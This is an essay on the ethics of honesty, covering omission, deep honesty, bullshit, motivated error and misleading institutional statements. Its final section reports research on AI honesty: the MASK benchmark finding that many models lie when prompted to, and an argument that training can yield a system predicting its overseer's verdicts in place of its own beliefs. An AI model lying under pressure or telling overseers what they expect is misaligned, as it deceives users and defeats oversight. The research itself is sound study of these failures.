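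The sincere reporter passes the sunlight test even though his listener's plans collapse. The other two tests show what went wrong for her, but they don't make him a deceiver. Once she has explained how his rule for choosing what to report distorted her estimate, he can easily tell the next listener about the rule. If he decides not to because the next listener would stop relying on his reports, he no longer passes the sunlight test.

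## Must an honest speaker want to inform?

A speaker can avoid misleading anyone and still do very little to help people understand. On a narrow view of honesty, this isn't dishonest, because honesty only forbids misleading people. On a broad view, an honest person also wants listeners to understand more and makes some effort to help them do so. On both views, a car seller who denies a fault is dishonest. The views differ over a man who never lies or hints at anything false, but tells people as little as he can.

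### Penn's maxims

William Penn, the Quaker who founded Pennsylvania, took something like the narrow view. In his book of maxims, *Some Fruits of Solitude*, he tells readers to speak the truth whenever they speak, and says that misleading is halfway to lying and lying is the whole way to Hell. So he would not have excused the State Science Institute's statement on Rearden Metal. But two maxims later he says it is wise not to pry into secrets and honest not to reveal them. He adds that too much openness does the same harm as treachery, though without the malice.

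Penn calls keeping secrets *honest*, not just permissible, which makes sense if information can belong to someone. If a friend tells you about her illness, the news is hers, and passing it on is a bit like giving away her property. The argument works better for other people's secrets than for a speaker's own, and it doesn't settle who owns a fact that matters to two people. A car seller may think the slipping gearbox is his own business, but the buyer is about to pay for it. Penn's maxim on justice helps here, because it forbids sharing anything that might hurt another person unless keeping it secret could hurt others more.

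His advice not to pry also matters, because "I'd rather not say" protects a secret only among people who think it bad manners to press for more. If listeners do press, the speaker may have to choose between revealing the secret and lying.

### Why not say everything?

Kant and Nagel both thought complete candour unwise. According to Mahon, Kant held that everyone has secrets and dares not confide blindly in others, because most people are base enough to exploit what they hear and many can't judge what they may repeat. He advised people to share their views on government and religion only with an intelligent friend who has the same general outlook. Nagel thought that only "a maniac" would express absolutely everything to anyone. Children have to learn to keep some thoughts to themselves to get on with other people. In Nagel's view, this also lets them develop an inner life, which they can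 later share with people close to them.

These are mainly arguments about prudence, and Mahon observes that a candid remark can be foolish without being morally wrong. In a Richmal Crompton story he mentions, eleven-year-old William hears a Christmas sermon on truthfulness and decides to be candid all day. When his relatives ask whether he likes his presents, a book on church history and a geometry set, he says no and explains that he isn't interested in church history, has a geometry set at school, and wouldn't want one even if he didn't.

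Kant and Nagel show that the wish to inform needs limits, and that an honest person needs some way of knowing when to stop. They don't refute the broad view, because few of its defenders want people to behave like William.

### Can the narrow view explain dishonest silences?

The philosopher Christian Miller has worked out the narrow view in most detail, and Byerly (2022) sets out Miller's account in *Intellectual Honesty and Intellectual Transparency*. For Miller, honesty is a reliable disposition not to intentionally distort the facts as one sees them. A distortion can be intentional without being consciously planned, as long as the speaker favours it at some level. An honest person must also have good motives, feel no strong temptation to distort the facts, and use practical wisdom to work out what honesty requires.

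Miller thinks some silences are dishonest because they distort the facts. A wife asks her husband where he was last night. He says he was at the bar with the guys, which is true, but leaves out that he then went home with another woman. This is dishonest both in Miller's view and by the intention test. In a second version, she asks whether he went home with another woman, and he walks away without answering. Miller calls this dishonest too, because he thinks the husband is trying to mislead her.

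The second verdict is less secure. Suppose the wife's credence that he went home with someone is 0.3. She thinks he would walk away half the time if he had, and 5% of the time if he hadn't. After he walks away, her credence should be

(0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.05) ≈ 0.81

His silence has brought her closer to the truth. He may still have been trying to mislead her, if he hoped she would drop the subject and go on believing he was faithful. But if he just couldn't bear to tell her, and expected her to draw the obvious conclusion, Miller has no grounds for calling him dishonest.

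Byerly adds the case of a husband who doesn't care whether his wife learns the truth and ignores her question because answering is a bother. He isn't trying to mislead her, so on Miller's account he needn't be dishonest, although most people would think he has treated her badly.

Miller does ask for some openness, because he counts forthrightness as part of honesty. Being forthright means giving people enough of the relevant facts to avoid misleading them. He distinguishes this from frankness, which means sharing more than duty requires, and says a person can be honest without being frank. But the indifferent husband's wife seems entitled to an answer, so he isn't merely failing to be frank.

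Byerly finds it illuminating to explain such cases by the listener's right to know. This would explain what the husband did wrong without attributing to him an intention he lacks. It would also explain why a householder owes the Gestapo no information about his attic. Miller, by contrast, leans towards calling it dishonest, though perhaps justified, to withhold that information. But violating someone's rights isn't always dishonest. If the husband openly refused to pay his share of the rent, he would wrong his wife without deceiving her. The same may be true when he openly refuses to answer.

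### Deep honesty

Advocates of "deep honesty" ask for much more than Miller does. A shallowly honest person, in their terms, avoids saying false things but picks true ones for the effect they will have. A deeply honest person explains what she actually believes and leaves the listener to decide how to respond. For example:

- A shallowly honest applicant for funding writes an optimistic proposal and leaves out his worries about the project. A deeply honest one describes its weaknesses.
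- A shallowly honest employee tells her manager what is going well and tries to fix everything else before anyone notices. A deeply honest one reports the problems.
- A shallowly honest organizer tells a rejected applicant that the programme was very competitive. A deeply honest one explains where the application fell short.

The main argument for deep honesty is that listeners know things that speakers don't. The manager may have seen the same problem before and know a way around it, but she can't help if the employee has hidden it from her. Speakers also tend to overrate the messages they choose. If five ways of presenting a project would work equally well, and the applicant's guesses about how well each would work have a typical error of one point, he will pick the one he has overrated most, by a little over a point on average. This is a reason to distrust clever presentation, though a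 deeply honest speaker also has to guess what the listener would find most useful.

Advocates of deep honesty acknowledge that it has limits. It doesn't mean giving a supermarket cashier the answer you would give a therapist, and it doesn't excuse unkindness. They don't recommend it with people who want information in order to do harm. They suggest that a speaker who isn't being open can at least say so, by warning that she is arguing for one side or avoiding a subject. The three people who proposed the idea did so anonymously, and admitted that they were holding something back. One of them had told American border officials about a conference instead of just saying that he was visiting friends, and was questioned for about half an hour as a result.

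Critics pointed out that openness can burden the listener. An employee who tells his boss that he is evading tax gives her a problem she didn't ask for. A boss who tells a subordinate that he finds her attractive may be harassing her, however sincere he is. One critic gave the example of a woman who turns a man down because of a scar on his face. Some men would want to know the reason and others would be miserable to hear it, so the critic thought she should wait for him to ask. This seems a good rule for painful subjects, because speakers are poor judges of whether their confessions will help anyone.

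Deep honesty has an active and a passive form. The active form requires an intent to inform, because the speaker tries to share whatever the listener would most want to know. The passive form only requires her to avoid steering the listener towards a conclusion, but even this is stricter than the narrow view. Anna, who kept some facts about fetal development from Bob because she thought they would lead him astray, would fail the passive form even if she had warned him that he wasn't hearing the whole case.

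### Seeking the truth and getting it across

The fullest statement of the broad view comes from research on organizations. Cooper, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Honest Behavior*, reviewed 169 empirical articles from 15 journals and found that 73% dealt with whether people make true or false reports. Only 15% dealt with how much people disclose, and 12% with whether they put things in a way that others can understand. Cooper and colleagues think this leaves out most of honesty, which for them has three parts:

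1. Truth-seeking: looking for accurate information, checking it, and changing one's beliefs to fit.
2. Belief-speaking: reporting those beliefs accurately.
3. Fostering understanding: choosing what to disclose, and how to say it, so that the listener ends up with an accurate picture.

Cooper and colleagues give the example of a chief executive who reports his firm's earnings correctly but in such a cheerful tone that shareholders misjudge its health. If he chose the tone to mislead them, he is dishonest on the narrow view too. The views differ if he didn't, because Cooper and colleagues hold that results matter as well as intentions. On their view, a person who means to be honest but often leaves people confused is less honest than one who succeeds.

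That seems too harsh on people who explain things badly. Imagine two doctors who both want a patient to understand her diagnosis, one of whom doesn't realize how much jargon he uses. The patient has a reason to prefer the clearer doctor, but no reason to doubt the other's word. If she called him less honest for using jargon, she would lose a useful way of telling him apart from a doctor who confuses patients on purpose.

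Truth-seeking is a harder case. Suppose a car seller avoids looking at the gearbox so that he can say "I don't know of any problems" and mean it. Cooper and colleagues point out that listeners assume a speaker has been responsible about what he claims to know. The seller relies on that assumption, so he intends to mislead the buyer about how well informed he is, and someone who holds the narrow view can condemn him for it.

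A sincere believer in a flat earth is different, because he isn't hiding how he reached his conclusion. In *Can We Be Honest* (Miller's Book Review), Christian Miller accepts that such people can be honest and that other virtues govern how they form their beliefs. In *Honesty and the Truth*, Dougherty (2024) argues against the idea that honesty concerns the facts only as the speaker sees them.

### Politicians who speak their minds

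The dispute matters in politics. At various points in Donald Trump's first presidency, about 75% of Republicans told pollsters that he was honest, while fact-checkers at the *Washington Post* counted more than 30,000 false or misleading statements. His supporters may have been judging whether he said what he thought, whereas the fact-checkers were judging whether his statements were true.

Lasser, Aroyehun and colleagues (2022), in *From Alternative conceptions of honesty to alternative facts in communications*, looked for both ideas of honesty in tweets that members of the US Congress posted from 2011 to 2022. They use "belief-speaking" for talk that expresses beliefs and feelings without regard to accuracy, which is looser than Cooper and colleagues' meaning. The study had several steps:

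1. They drew up two lists of 37 keywords, using ratings from about 50 people. Words such as "feel" and "opinion" suggested belief-speaking, and words such as "evidence" and "examine" suggested truth-seeking.
2. They scored about 3.9 million tweets by how close their wording was in meaning to each list.
3. They checked the scores against human judgements. Given one tweet that people thought typical of belief-speaking and one that they didn't, the score would rank the two correctly about 82% of the time. For truth-seeking it was 77%.
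4. They followed the links in the tweets and looked up each website in the ratings of NewsGuard, which scores news sites out of 100 for trustworthiness.

Belief-speaking and truth-seeking language became more common in both parties, especially after the 2016 election. Among Republicans, tweets with more belief-speaking linked to less trustworthy sites. The main analysis found no such relationship among Democrats, but an analysis using a second set of ratings did. In both parties, tweets with more truth-seeking language linked to more trustworthy sites.

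Lasser and colleagues report that a 10% increase in belief-speaking was associated with a fall of 12.8 points in source quality for Republicans. That figure may be too high. Their slope is −0.128 on a quality scale from 0 to 1, so if a 10% increase means 0.1 on their similarity scale, the predicted fall is about 1.3 points.

The study measures vocabulary, which is an imperfect guide to honesty. A politician can write "the evidence is clear" about something he knows to be false, and "I feel" about something he has studied for years. NewsGuard also rates whole websites, not individual articles. Still, the results give the broad view some support, at least for Republicans. Voters who admire a politician for speaking his mind can't assume that he has taken care to form accurate beliefs.

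### The manager who steals

Carol owns a pastry shop, and her manager, Dave, is embezzling large sums from it. A friend of both knows this because Dave told him after making him swear to keep it secret. If the friend says nothing, Carol may lose her business.

On the narrow view, he can stay silent without being dishonest, provided that he isn't trying to keep her trust in Dave alive. He will find this hard to sustain. If Carol says over dinner that she is lucky to have Dave, even a nod would mislead her. If she asks whether Dave is stealing, "no" would be a lie, and a refusal would nearly give the secret away. Suppose she thinks there is a 5% chance that he knows of a theft, that he would certainly refuse to answer if he did, and that he would refuse 2% of the time if he didn't. His refusal would raise her credence to

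(0.05 × 1) / (0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.02) ≈ 0.72

On the broad view, the friend should want Carol to know, but he has given Dave his word. Many people count keeping promises as part of honesty, so a broad enough view may give him reason both to tell Carol and to stay silent. Mahon thinks it would be wrong to be candid about something one has promised not to discuss, such as a friend's financial troubles. Penn's exception for greater harm fits this case better, because Dave's secret is ruining someone else. The friend should probably tell Dave that he can't keep the secret, give him a day or two to confess, and then go to Carol.

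The friend's reason for telling Carol has more to do with loyalty and harm than with honesty. If a stranger overheard Dave boasting in a café and, like the friend, said nothing to Carol, hardly anyone would call the stranger dishonest, even though he knew just as much. Carol would feel more betrayed by her friend because he owed her more. The friend could have avoided much of this by telling Dave at the start that he couldn't promise to keep a secret that might hurt Carol.

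### Duties to disclose

Some jobs carry a duty to volunteer information. Carson, whom Mahon quotes, holds that withholding information can be deception when a person is clearly expected to provide it, has promised to, or has a professional obligation to.

Suppose Carol hires an accountant to check her books. She starts with a 5% credence that someone is stealing, and thinks that a competent accountant would find and report nine thefts in ten. If his report mentions no theft, her credence should fall to

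(0.05 × 0.1) / (0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95) ≈ 0.005

An accountant who found the theft and left it out of his report has cut the reader's suspicion to about a tenth of what it was. Under the narrow view, this is dishonest if he meant the report to reassure her.

Now suppose Carol thinks accountants only check the arithmetic. The accountant's silence about the theft leaves her estimate at 5%, but he has failed in his duty just as badly. So the expectation Carson describes can make silence misleading, while a professional obligation can make silence wrong even when it misleads nobody.

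Codes of ethics often list the duty to make full disclosures separately from the duty not to misrepresent. Cooper and colleagues report that both are common themes in research on such codes, and they take this as support for counting disclosure as part of honesty. It could equally suggest that the people who write codes know that a ban on misrepresentation won't make anyone volunteer information.

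Even Cooper and colleagues don't require disclosure everywhere. They think a negotiator is dishonest if she invents a rival offer, but not if she says she can't reveal her lowest acceptable price. The other side can protect itself by asking good questions. In a study they describe, hiring managers were more likely to admit to past complaints when an applicant asked how many major complaints there had been since a lawsuit than when the applicant asked them to confirm that there had been none. But Carol can't protect herself this way if she has never thought of Dave as a possible thief, and duties to disclose matter most to people who, like her, don't know what to ask.

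### Honesty against kindness

People more often keep quiet to spare someone's feelings than to protect an embezzler. Le and Chopik (2025), in *Harnessing the benefits of honesty*, describe research in which people overestimated how much the truth would hurt others, which can make them less willing to tell it. Suppose a man thinks that explaining why a colleague's talk went badly would hurt her by 8 on some scale and help her by 6. He says nothing. If it would really have hurt her by only 4, he has misjudged what was kind. (These numbers are invented.)

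In the experiments on silence mentioned earlier, communicators were often more inclined than their listeners to prefer an omission to a kind lie, which suggests a related mistake. Cooper and colleagues also criticize dodging a painful question or answering it vaguely. A speaker who does this is trying to be both honest and kind but often manages neither, because the listener learns nothing she can use.

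These findings are a good reason to be more open with people, but they don't show that silence is dishonest. The man who spares his colleague misjudges how she would feel, but he doesn't try to give her a false belief unless he lets her think the talk went well.

Telling the truth can also be selfish and unkind. Levine and Munguia Gomez (2020), in *“I’m Just Being Honest.” When and Why Honesty Enables Help Versus Harm*, ran five experiments with real incentives, using advice-giving and economic games. Participants were more willing to act selfishly, and to justify doing so, when the selfish choice was also the honest one. So a speaker can intend to inform someone without caring about her at all.

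People's public statements about honesty are a poor guide to which view they hold. According to *Unconditional Honesty* (2023), most people lie frequently and privately hold nuanced opinions about lying. In public, though, they tend to take absolute positions, such as that lying is never ethical, and they reward others for doing the same.

### One virtue or two?

Byerly's own subject is a trait he calls intellectual transparency. A transparent person faithfully shares her perspective on whatever others are trying to find out, because she wants to improve their understanding. This takes skill, since she has to know her own mind and foresee how people will interpret her words. Her perspective includes more than her beliefs, so she may share an argument she can't answer, or a doubt about her evidence, even if she has no opinion on the conclusion.

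Transparency is not quite the same as intent to inform, since it can move a listener away from what the speaker believes. If Anna told Bob everything she knew about fetal development, she would be open with him, but she would expect him to move away from the view she hopes to persuade him of.

Byerly does not decide whether transparency is an ideal form of honesty or a separate virtue. He suggests asking whether someone who shares more than duty requires is *more honest* for doing so. People do say "she was very honest with me" about a friend who told them more than she had to, which supports answering yes. If the answer is no, he thinks transparency is the more basic virtue, because concern for other people's understanding explains why it matters not to deceive them.

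The case for two virtues seems stronger, because people can have either without the other. A gossip may tell his friends nearly everything he knows but also make things up. A reserved woman may tell her friends almost nothing, yet they can rely completely on what she says. If she talked more, they would learn more from her but have no more reason to believe her.

What we call the failures also matters, because when Carol finds out about Dave, she will want to know whether her friend lied to her or only kept quiet. If he only kept quiet, she may still end the friendship, but she can go on believing the other things he told her.

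## Whose intention counts when motives are mixed, hidden or absent?

Carol's friend knew why he kept quiet about the theft. Many speakers couldn't explain themselves as clearly, because they had several reasons for what they said or hadn't thought about whether it was true. This makes it harder to tell how they meant to affect the listener's beliefs, and sometimes they didn't mean to affect those beliefs at all.

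### Telling the truth for other reasons

Davis asks how often people shape what they say for any purpose besides giving listeners useful information, and answers, "Every time you open your mouth". The reader who proposed the three intentions conceded much the same. So if honesty required wanting only to inform, nobody would be honest.

Requiring instead that informing be the speaker's *main* motive gives odd results. A man who tells a woman about her husband's affair out of spite mainly wants to hurt her. A car seller who mentions the slipping gearbox for fear of a lawsuit mainly wants to stay out of court. Yet both intend the listener to believe what they themselves believe. Spite and fear are their reasons for informing the listener and don't compete with that intention, just as a bricklayer's desire for wages doesn't compete with his intention to lay bricks.

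An ulterior motive matters more when it changes what the speaker would have said. Suppose a financial adviser knows which of two funds is better, and earns more commission on fund B. When B is better, she always recommends it. When A is better, she still recommends B 60% of the time. A client who starts at 0.5 and knows all this should respond to a recommendation of B with a credence of

(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.63

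Suppose a financial adviser earns a commission on fund B and recommends it whether or not it is the better fund. A client who thinks she is impartial will become certain that B is better. When B really is better, she is telling him what she believes about the funds. But if she hides the commission so that he will go on thinking her impartial, she intends to mislead him about how she chooses. She could avoid this by telling him about the commission, though he would then learn less from her advice.

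Sometimes the listener can allow for the speaker's motive without help. An applicant who writes that he placed in the "top 400" of a national competition wants to impress. An experienced reader will infer that he placed between 301st and 400th, because otherwise he would have written "top 300".

A speaker can be honest even if informing people isn't his main motive, as long as he doesn't aim to mislead them, including by letting them think he is more impartial than he is.

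### Not caring whether it is true

An estate agent tells a couple that the previous tenants loved the flat, but he has no idea whether they did. Heidenreich uses a similar example to explain what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit. For Frankfurt, a liar has to keep track of the truth to mislead people about it, while a bullshitter ignores it.

The agent doesn't seem to intend to inform, mislead or conceal. He has no belief about the tenants that he could share with the couple or hide from them. He also isn't trying to give them a belief he thinks is false, because for all he knows it is true.

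Logicians have tried to capture this with the same symbols they use for lying. In Caminada's definition, a speaker *i* bullshits when

Cᵢp ∧ ¬Bᵢp ∧ ¬Bᵢ¬p

meaning that he communicates *p* but believes neither *p* nor its opposite. Sakama and colleagues add a stronger form, "intentional bullshit", in which he also intends the listener to believe *p*. The weaker form suits a consultant who charges by the length of his report. He doesn't mind whether anyone believes the padding, as long as he looks knowledgeable.

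These formulas describe a lack of belief, but Frankfurt was describing a lack of interest in the truth, and people can have one without the other. A quiz contestant who guesses "Vienna" fits Caminada's formula, but she isn't bullshitting, because everyone can see that she is guessing. A politician may believe that crime is falling but say so because the line polls well. He doesn't fit the formula, even though he would have said the same thing whatever he believed.

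A more serious objection is that the estate agent *does* intend to mislead the couple, about himself. He wants them to think he knows something about the tenants, though he knows he doesn't. Frankfurt thought that a bullshitter hides his indifference to the truth. If so, the agent fails the intention test without our adding a fourth intention. Two friends trading grand theories in a pub would still pass if neither supposes that the other has checked anything, but they aren't being dishonest.

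Some philosophers would also say that the agent deceives the couple about the tenants. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael has no belief about the condition of a bridge but convinces Gertrude that it is safe, and it turns out to be dangerous. On one of Carson's definitions, Michael has deceived her, because a deceiver needs only to lack the belief he passes on. Seana Shiffrin goes further and says that people lie when they assert something without qualification and have no view on whether it is true.

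Here the arithmetic works better than the verbal definition of misleading. If having no idea means a credence of 0.5, and Gertrude also starts at 0.5, then when Michael raises her credence to 0.95, he creates a gap of 0.45 between her credence and his. It seems right to count this as misleading her about the bridge, even though Michael doesn't think what he tells her is false.

Heidenreich says that people tolerate bullshit more readily than lies, as Frankfurt observed. Sakama and colleagues conclude that a speaker should prefer intentional bullshit to a lie when possible, because it departs less from what he believes. This view has some merit. Suppose one bridge in ten is unsafe. A liar who knows which bridges are unsafe, and calls them safe, sends every listener he lies to onto an unsafe bridge, while Michael, a bullshitter who calls every bridge safe, sends only one listener in ten. But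 once Gertrude discovers what the liar is like, she can learn something by reversing what he says, whereas she can never learn anything from Michael.

### Motives the speaker can't see

A man tells his boss that he will arrive in ten minutes, and he takes twenty. One contributor to a LessWrong discussion used cases of lateness to separate several kinds of speaker:

- He invents an excuse for being late, knowing it is false.
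- He says "ten minutes" without thinking about it. If a friend had asked him privately, with nothing at stake, he would have said twenty straight away.
- He would have told the friend ten as well. But if he had gone through the journey step by step, he would have found that he had left out the usual delays, perhaps because he didn't want to think about them.
- He made a careful estimate, which was wrong.

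The contributor called the first two speakers liars and the last two not.

Scott Alexander and Zack Davis disagree about whether someone who makes a self-serving error without being conscious of it is lying. In *Against Lie Inflation*, Alexander argued that people should keep the word "lie" for statements the speaker knows are false. He was responding to Jessica Taylor, who also applies it to some of these unconscious errors. Alexander argued that everyone is biased, so if bias counts as lying, calling someone a liar tells us nothing about him. He also thought the broader use would make people angrier. He would listen if someone told him he might be biased, but he would get defensive if the same person called him a liar. And he expected people to draw the line wherever it suited them, calling their opponents liars and treating their friends' errors as ordinary human failings.

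Davis agreed that the word must exclude something, but said that Taylor's usage did. He objected more strongly to the argument about anger, saying that if a man's words mislead people who trust him, and he could reasonably have avoided it, his reaction to hearing this doesn't change what he did. Alexander replied that choosing a definition is more like designing a programming language. If programmers keep forgetting the semicolons and their programs crash, that is a good reason not to require semicolons. Alexander seems right, because the two men were disputing only what to call the speaker's conduct. His argument is a reason to use a different word for the third speaker, but not to excuse him.

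Davis also argued that a narrow definition gives guilty people a defence. He quoted Ruby Bloom's description of a workplace where staff falsely told clients that a feature already existed and that other clients were using it. Bloom thought the staff lied to themselves about lying, so that if you searched their thoughts, you would never find "I'm lying".

Davis's most radical suggestion was that conscious lying might be rare, in which case the dictionary definition of "lie" describes few of the things people call lies. He compared the word to "zaxlebax", which the philosopher Roderick Long invented and defined as "a metallic sphere, like the Washington Monument". Anyone who uses that word correctly has to believe something false about the monument. Alexander answered that plenty of guilty criminals say they are innocent, and that they are surely lying. Neither man had figures on how common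 conscious lying is. Davis left that question for another occasion, and said he usually prefers words like "motivated" and "misleading" when intent is hard to establish.

Taylor argued that blaming only conscious deception gives an advantage to people who can conveniently forget things and avoid looking at their own motives. Another reader replied that people can blame unconscious deception less without excusing it entirely. One reason to treat conscious lies more severely, this reader said, is that a liar can put more planning into them. Another is that unconscious deception is hard to tell from an innocent mistake, so punishing it will make many people feel wronged.

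The reader then applied Taylor's standard to her, suggesting that she had overstated her case from an unconscious wish to win and asking whether that was lying too. She accepted the point about her motive, called the overstatement hyperbole, and said she weakly thought it was a lie, which was consistent with her standard. A third reader was alarmed at the idea of people routinely diagnosing each other's motives in public, because it would favour whoever was more charismatic over whoever was right.

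By the definitions used here, someone can intend to mislead without consciously planning to. The second late man believes, in the ordinary sense, that the journey takes twenty minutes, since he would say so if nothing depended on it. He gives his boss a shorter time because it sounds better, so he intends to mislead her. The third man believes the estimate he gives her, so his fault lies in how he came to believe it.

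Other people can sometimes detect that fault from the man's behavior. Davis notes that motivated reasoning responds to incentives in a way that simple mistakes don't. If the man's estimates are too short for his boss but about right for a colleague who doesn't care when he arrives, the pattern suggests a motive. So does arguing every time someone shows him his record. Someone who has made a simple mistake, such as saying that 57 is a prime number, will normally just say "oops" on learning that it is 3 × 19.

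The law doesn't always excuse the third speaker. The federal False Claims Act, which covers false claims for government money, treats deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth as equivalent to knowledge. This resembles the "should have known" standard in the case of the dealer and the tune-up. The Act lets a court hold people responsible for careless beliefs without having to decide whether they lied.

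### Definitions without a conscious aim

Some writers avoid the problem of hidden motives by defining lying without reference to conscious intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia quotes Smith, who counts any behaviour as lying if its *function* is to give others false information or deprive them of true information. A behaviour's function is roughly what it is there to do, whether or not anyone is aware of it. Davis suggests that distorted beliefs can be adaptive because they help people deceive others. If the third late man's optimism persists because it placates his boss, it is a lie under Smith's definition.

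But the second half of the definition is far too broad. The curtain on a voting booth is there to deprive other people of true information, so by that definition a voter who draws it is lying, as is anyone who seals an envelope.

Chisholm and Feehan allow that people can deceive without intending to. Suppose Steffi tells Paul that there is a talk on "Lewis and the Christians" on Friday. She means the philosopher David Lewis, but Paul thinks she means C. S. Lewis. On this broad view, she has deceived him. One advantage of the view is that it recognizes Paul is mistaken because of what she said, which matters if he turns up on Friday. Many philosophers reject it and say that Steffi "misled" Paul, keeping "deceive" for intentional cases. They have a good reason. On the broad view, allowing someone to remain ignorant can also be deception, so without a requirement of intention, you would be deceiving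 everyone you could have told about a distant earthquake but didn't.

The essay *on lies and liars* defines a lie as communicating "anti-information", which predictably makes people more wrong about the world or about what the speaker believes. By this definition, Steffi didn't lie if nobody could have foreseen the confusion. But the definition leaves open who must be able to predict the effect. If any well-informed observer will do, then a sincere believer in a flat earth lies whenever he explains his views. If it has to be the speaker, then once again the third late man didn't lie.

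A more precise criterion proposed on LessWrong takes the speaker's side of this question. Alice deceives Bob with a statement if she expects it to make him more surprised to learn the truth, as she understands it. Information theory measures a person's surprise at an outcome as −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability he had given it. For a yes-or-no claim, a speaker with credence *s* expects a listener with credence *h* to be surprised by

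−[*s* ln *h* + (1 − *s*) ln(1 − *h*)]

This is smallest when *h* = *s*, meaning that the listener is exactly as confident as the speaker. A statement is deceptive if the speaker expects it to raise the figure. The gearbox examples come out like this:

| What the speaker says | Speaker's credence that the gearbox is faulty | Buyer's credence, before and after | Expected surprise, before and after | Deceptive? |
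|---|---|---|---|---|
| A seller denies a fault he knows about | 0.95 | 0.30 → 0.05 | 1.16 → 2.85 | Yes |
| A mechanic exaggerates to one buyer | 0.70 | 0.30 → 0.99 | 0.95 → 1.39 | Yes |
| He exaggerates to another buyer | 0.70 | 0.50 → 0.99 | 0.69 → 1.39 | Yes |
| A distrusted seller truthfully says the gearbox is sound | 0.05 | 0.50 → 0.90 | 0.69 → 2.19 | Yes |
| He falsely says that it slips | 0.05 | 0.50 → 0.10 | 0.69 → 0.22 | No |

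The two rows about the mechanic improve on the notation used so far. He informed the first buyer and misled the second with the same exaggeration, if we measure by the simple gap between credences. If we measure by expected surprise, he deceived both, because he made them much too sure.

The criterion also explains why a patient doesn't deceive a cardiologist by describing her symptoms. She expects him to become confident of a diagnosis that she doesn't now think likely, so she expects his beliefs to move away from hers. But she also expects him to be right, so she doesn't expect her description to make the truth more surprising to him.

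The distrusted seller is the innocent case. He tells the buyer the truth about a good car, knowing that she will believe the opposite, so he counts as a deceiver under the criterion. He could avoid this only by saying something false or keeping quiet. The criterion doesn't distinguish between foreseeing a false belief and intending one, but this seller wishes the buyer would believe him, and he isn't being dishonest just because she won't.

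### Statements that nobody quite meant

Organizations make many statements that no single person chose. In Davis's version of the Rearden Metal story, the young scientist's boss never asks him for a misleading statement and doesn't need to. The scientist still aims to make the metal look bad, so the intention test applies to him.

A sincere estimate can mislead readers because someone other than its writer intends it to, or without anyone intending it. Suppose ten metallurgists each give an honest estimate of the chance that an alloy will crack. The estimates average 4%, and the highest is 10%. If their director publishes only the highest to scare people off, he intends to mislead them, although the metallurgist he quotes is sincere. Now suppose that the press office instead publishes whichever draft newspapers seem most likely to print. This is usually an alarming one, so readers still see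 the 10% estimate, although nobody set out to make the alloy look worse than it is.

It would be a mistake to invent an intention for the whole Institute just to have someone to blame. But somebody usually finds out how the selection works. If the press officer notices that it exaggerates every risk, and keeps it because the coverage helps funding, readers' false beliefs are now part of her plan. If she has never looked, she has been careless, much like the third late man. Readers need protection either way, and an outside auditor could provide some by comparing what the Institute publishes with what its metallurgists wrote. In Davis's story, the public has no trustworthy auditor.

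### What honesty means for an AI system

AI researchers face the same choice between looking for an intention and looking at how a system comes to produce its statements. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, take the second approach and describe AI "lies" as falsehoods that are actively selected for. This makes sense for a system trained by rewarding some answers over others, because if people reward reassuring falsehoods, the system will produce more of them, whether or not it intends anything. Taken alone, though, the description would also count fiction as lies when a system is trained to write good detective stories.

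Formal work on artificial agents often keeps intention in its definitions and represents it with a symbol, as in the logic that Heidenreich reviews. A symbol is enough to state a definition, but it doesn't provide a way to find out whether a particular system has the intention.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, had to deal with that problem in order to test real systems. They define lying as making a statement that differs from what the model believes, with the intent that the receiver believe the statement. They treat a further intent to mislead the receiver as optional, something that only some definitions include. The test has three steps:

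1. A prompt gives the model a reason to say something false, for example by asking for a press statement that the facts don't support.
2. Neutral questions establish what the model "believes", which here means what it consistently answers when nothing pushes it to lie.
3. A second AI model works out which position each answer takes, and a program compares them.

Ren and colleagues count the model as lying if the two positions differ. They wrote the situations so that a false statement could plausibly deceive someone, rather than checking for intent in the scoring.

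The researchers tested 30 leading models of the time on 1,500 examples. Among ten listed models, the share of lies ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. In a comparison of 27 models, those trained with more computing power answered the neutral questions more accurately (a rank correlation of 0.87) but scored lower on honesty (−0.60). This is good evidence that AI systems, like people, can be more accurate without being more honest. All these models are now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones.

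Comparing statements with beliefs works well for outright falsehoods, but it misses some cases that an intention test would cover. Ren and colleagues deliberately left out deception by omission, and they don't count evasive answers as lies. A model that answered a question about a gearbox with "It was serviced last month" would probably not be counted as lying.

The test also leaves unclear whose intention counts when some of its prompts ask the model for text that a user could show to other people. A press officer who knowingly drafts a false statement for a minister shares the minister's aim of getting the public to believe it, or at least agrees to serve that aim. It is therefore reasonable to call the draft a lie, but much of the intent behind it belongs to the person who asked for it.

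Other definitions leave out intention. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models*, call a model honest if it can recognize what it does and doesn't know (self-knowledge) and faithfully expresses what it knows (self-expression). On this definition, a model that is confidently wrong because it can't tell what it doesn't know is dishonest. People who rely on a model have good reason to want both qualities, but the definition puts an overconfident mistake in the same category as a deliberate falsehood, and the two may need quite different remedies.

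*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines an honest answer as the one most probable given the agent's own beliefs, and a truthful answer as one that is true. In its example, an AI weather reporter has measurements of temperature, rain and wind but none of sunshine. If it thinks sunshine more likely than not, "sunny" is its honest answer, even if the day was overcast.

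This definition is easy to work with mathematically, but it doesn't account for confidence. A reporter that thinks sunshine is 51% likely gives the same answer as one that thinks it is 99% likely. If the first reporter knows that listeners will take "sunny" to mean near certainty, its honest answer will leave them far too sure, much as the mechanic's exaggeration did.

Friedl and colleagues show why rewarding good answers may not produce an honest agent. Suppose developers train a system to say whether computer code is correct, using an engineer's verdicts, and every verdict in training is right. The system could learn to report what it believes about the code, or it could learn to predict what the engineer would say. Both policies score perfectly in training and differ only later, when the code contains a fault too subtle for the engineer to notice. Friedl and colleagues prove that a training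 method that doesn't distinguish between agents that perform equally well in training can't guarantee an honest one. The problem is worse if the engineer makes mistakes in training that follow a learnable pattern, because an agent that performs as well as possible will copy them.

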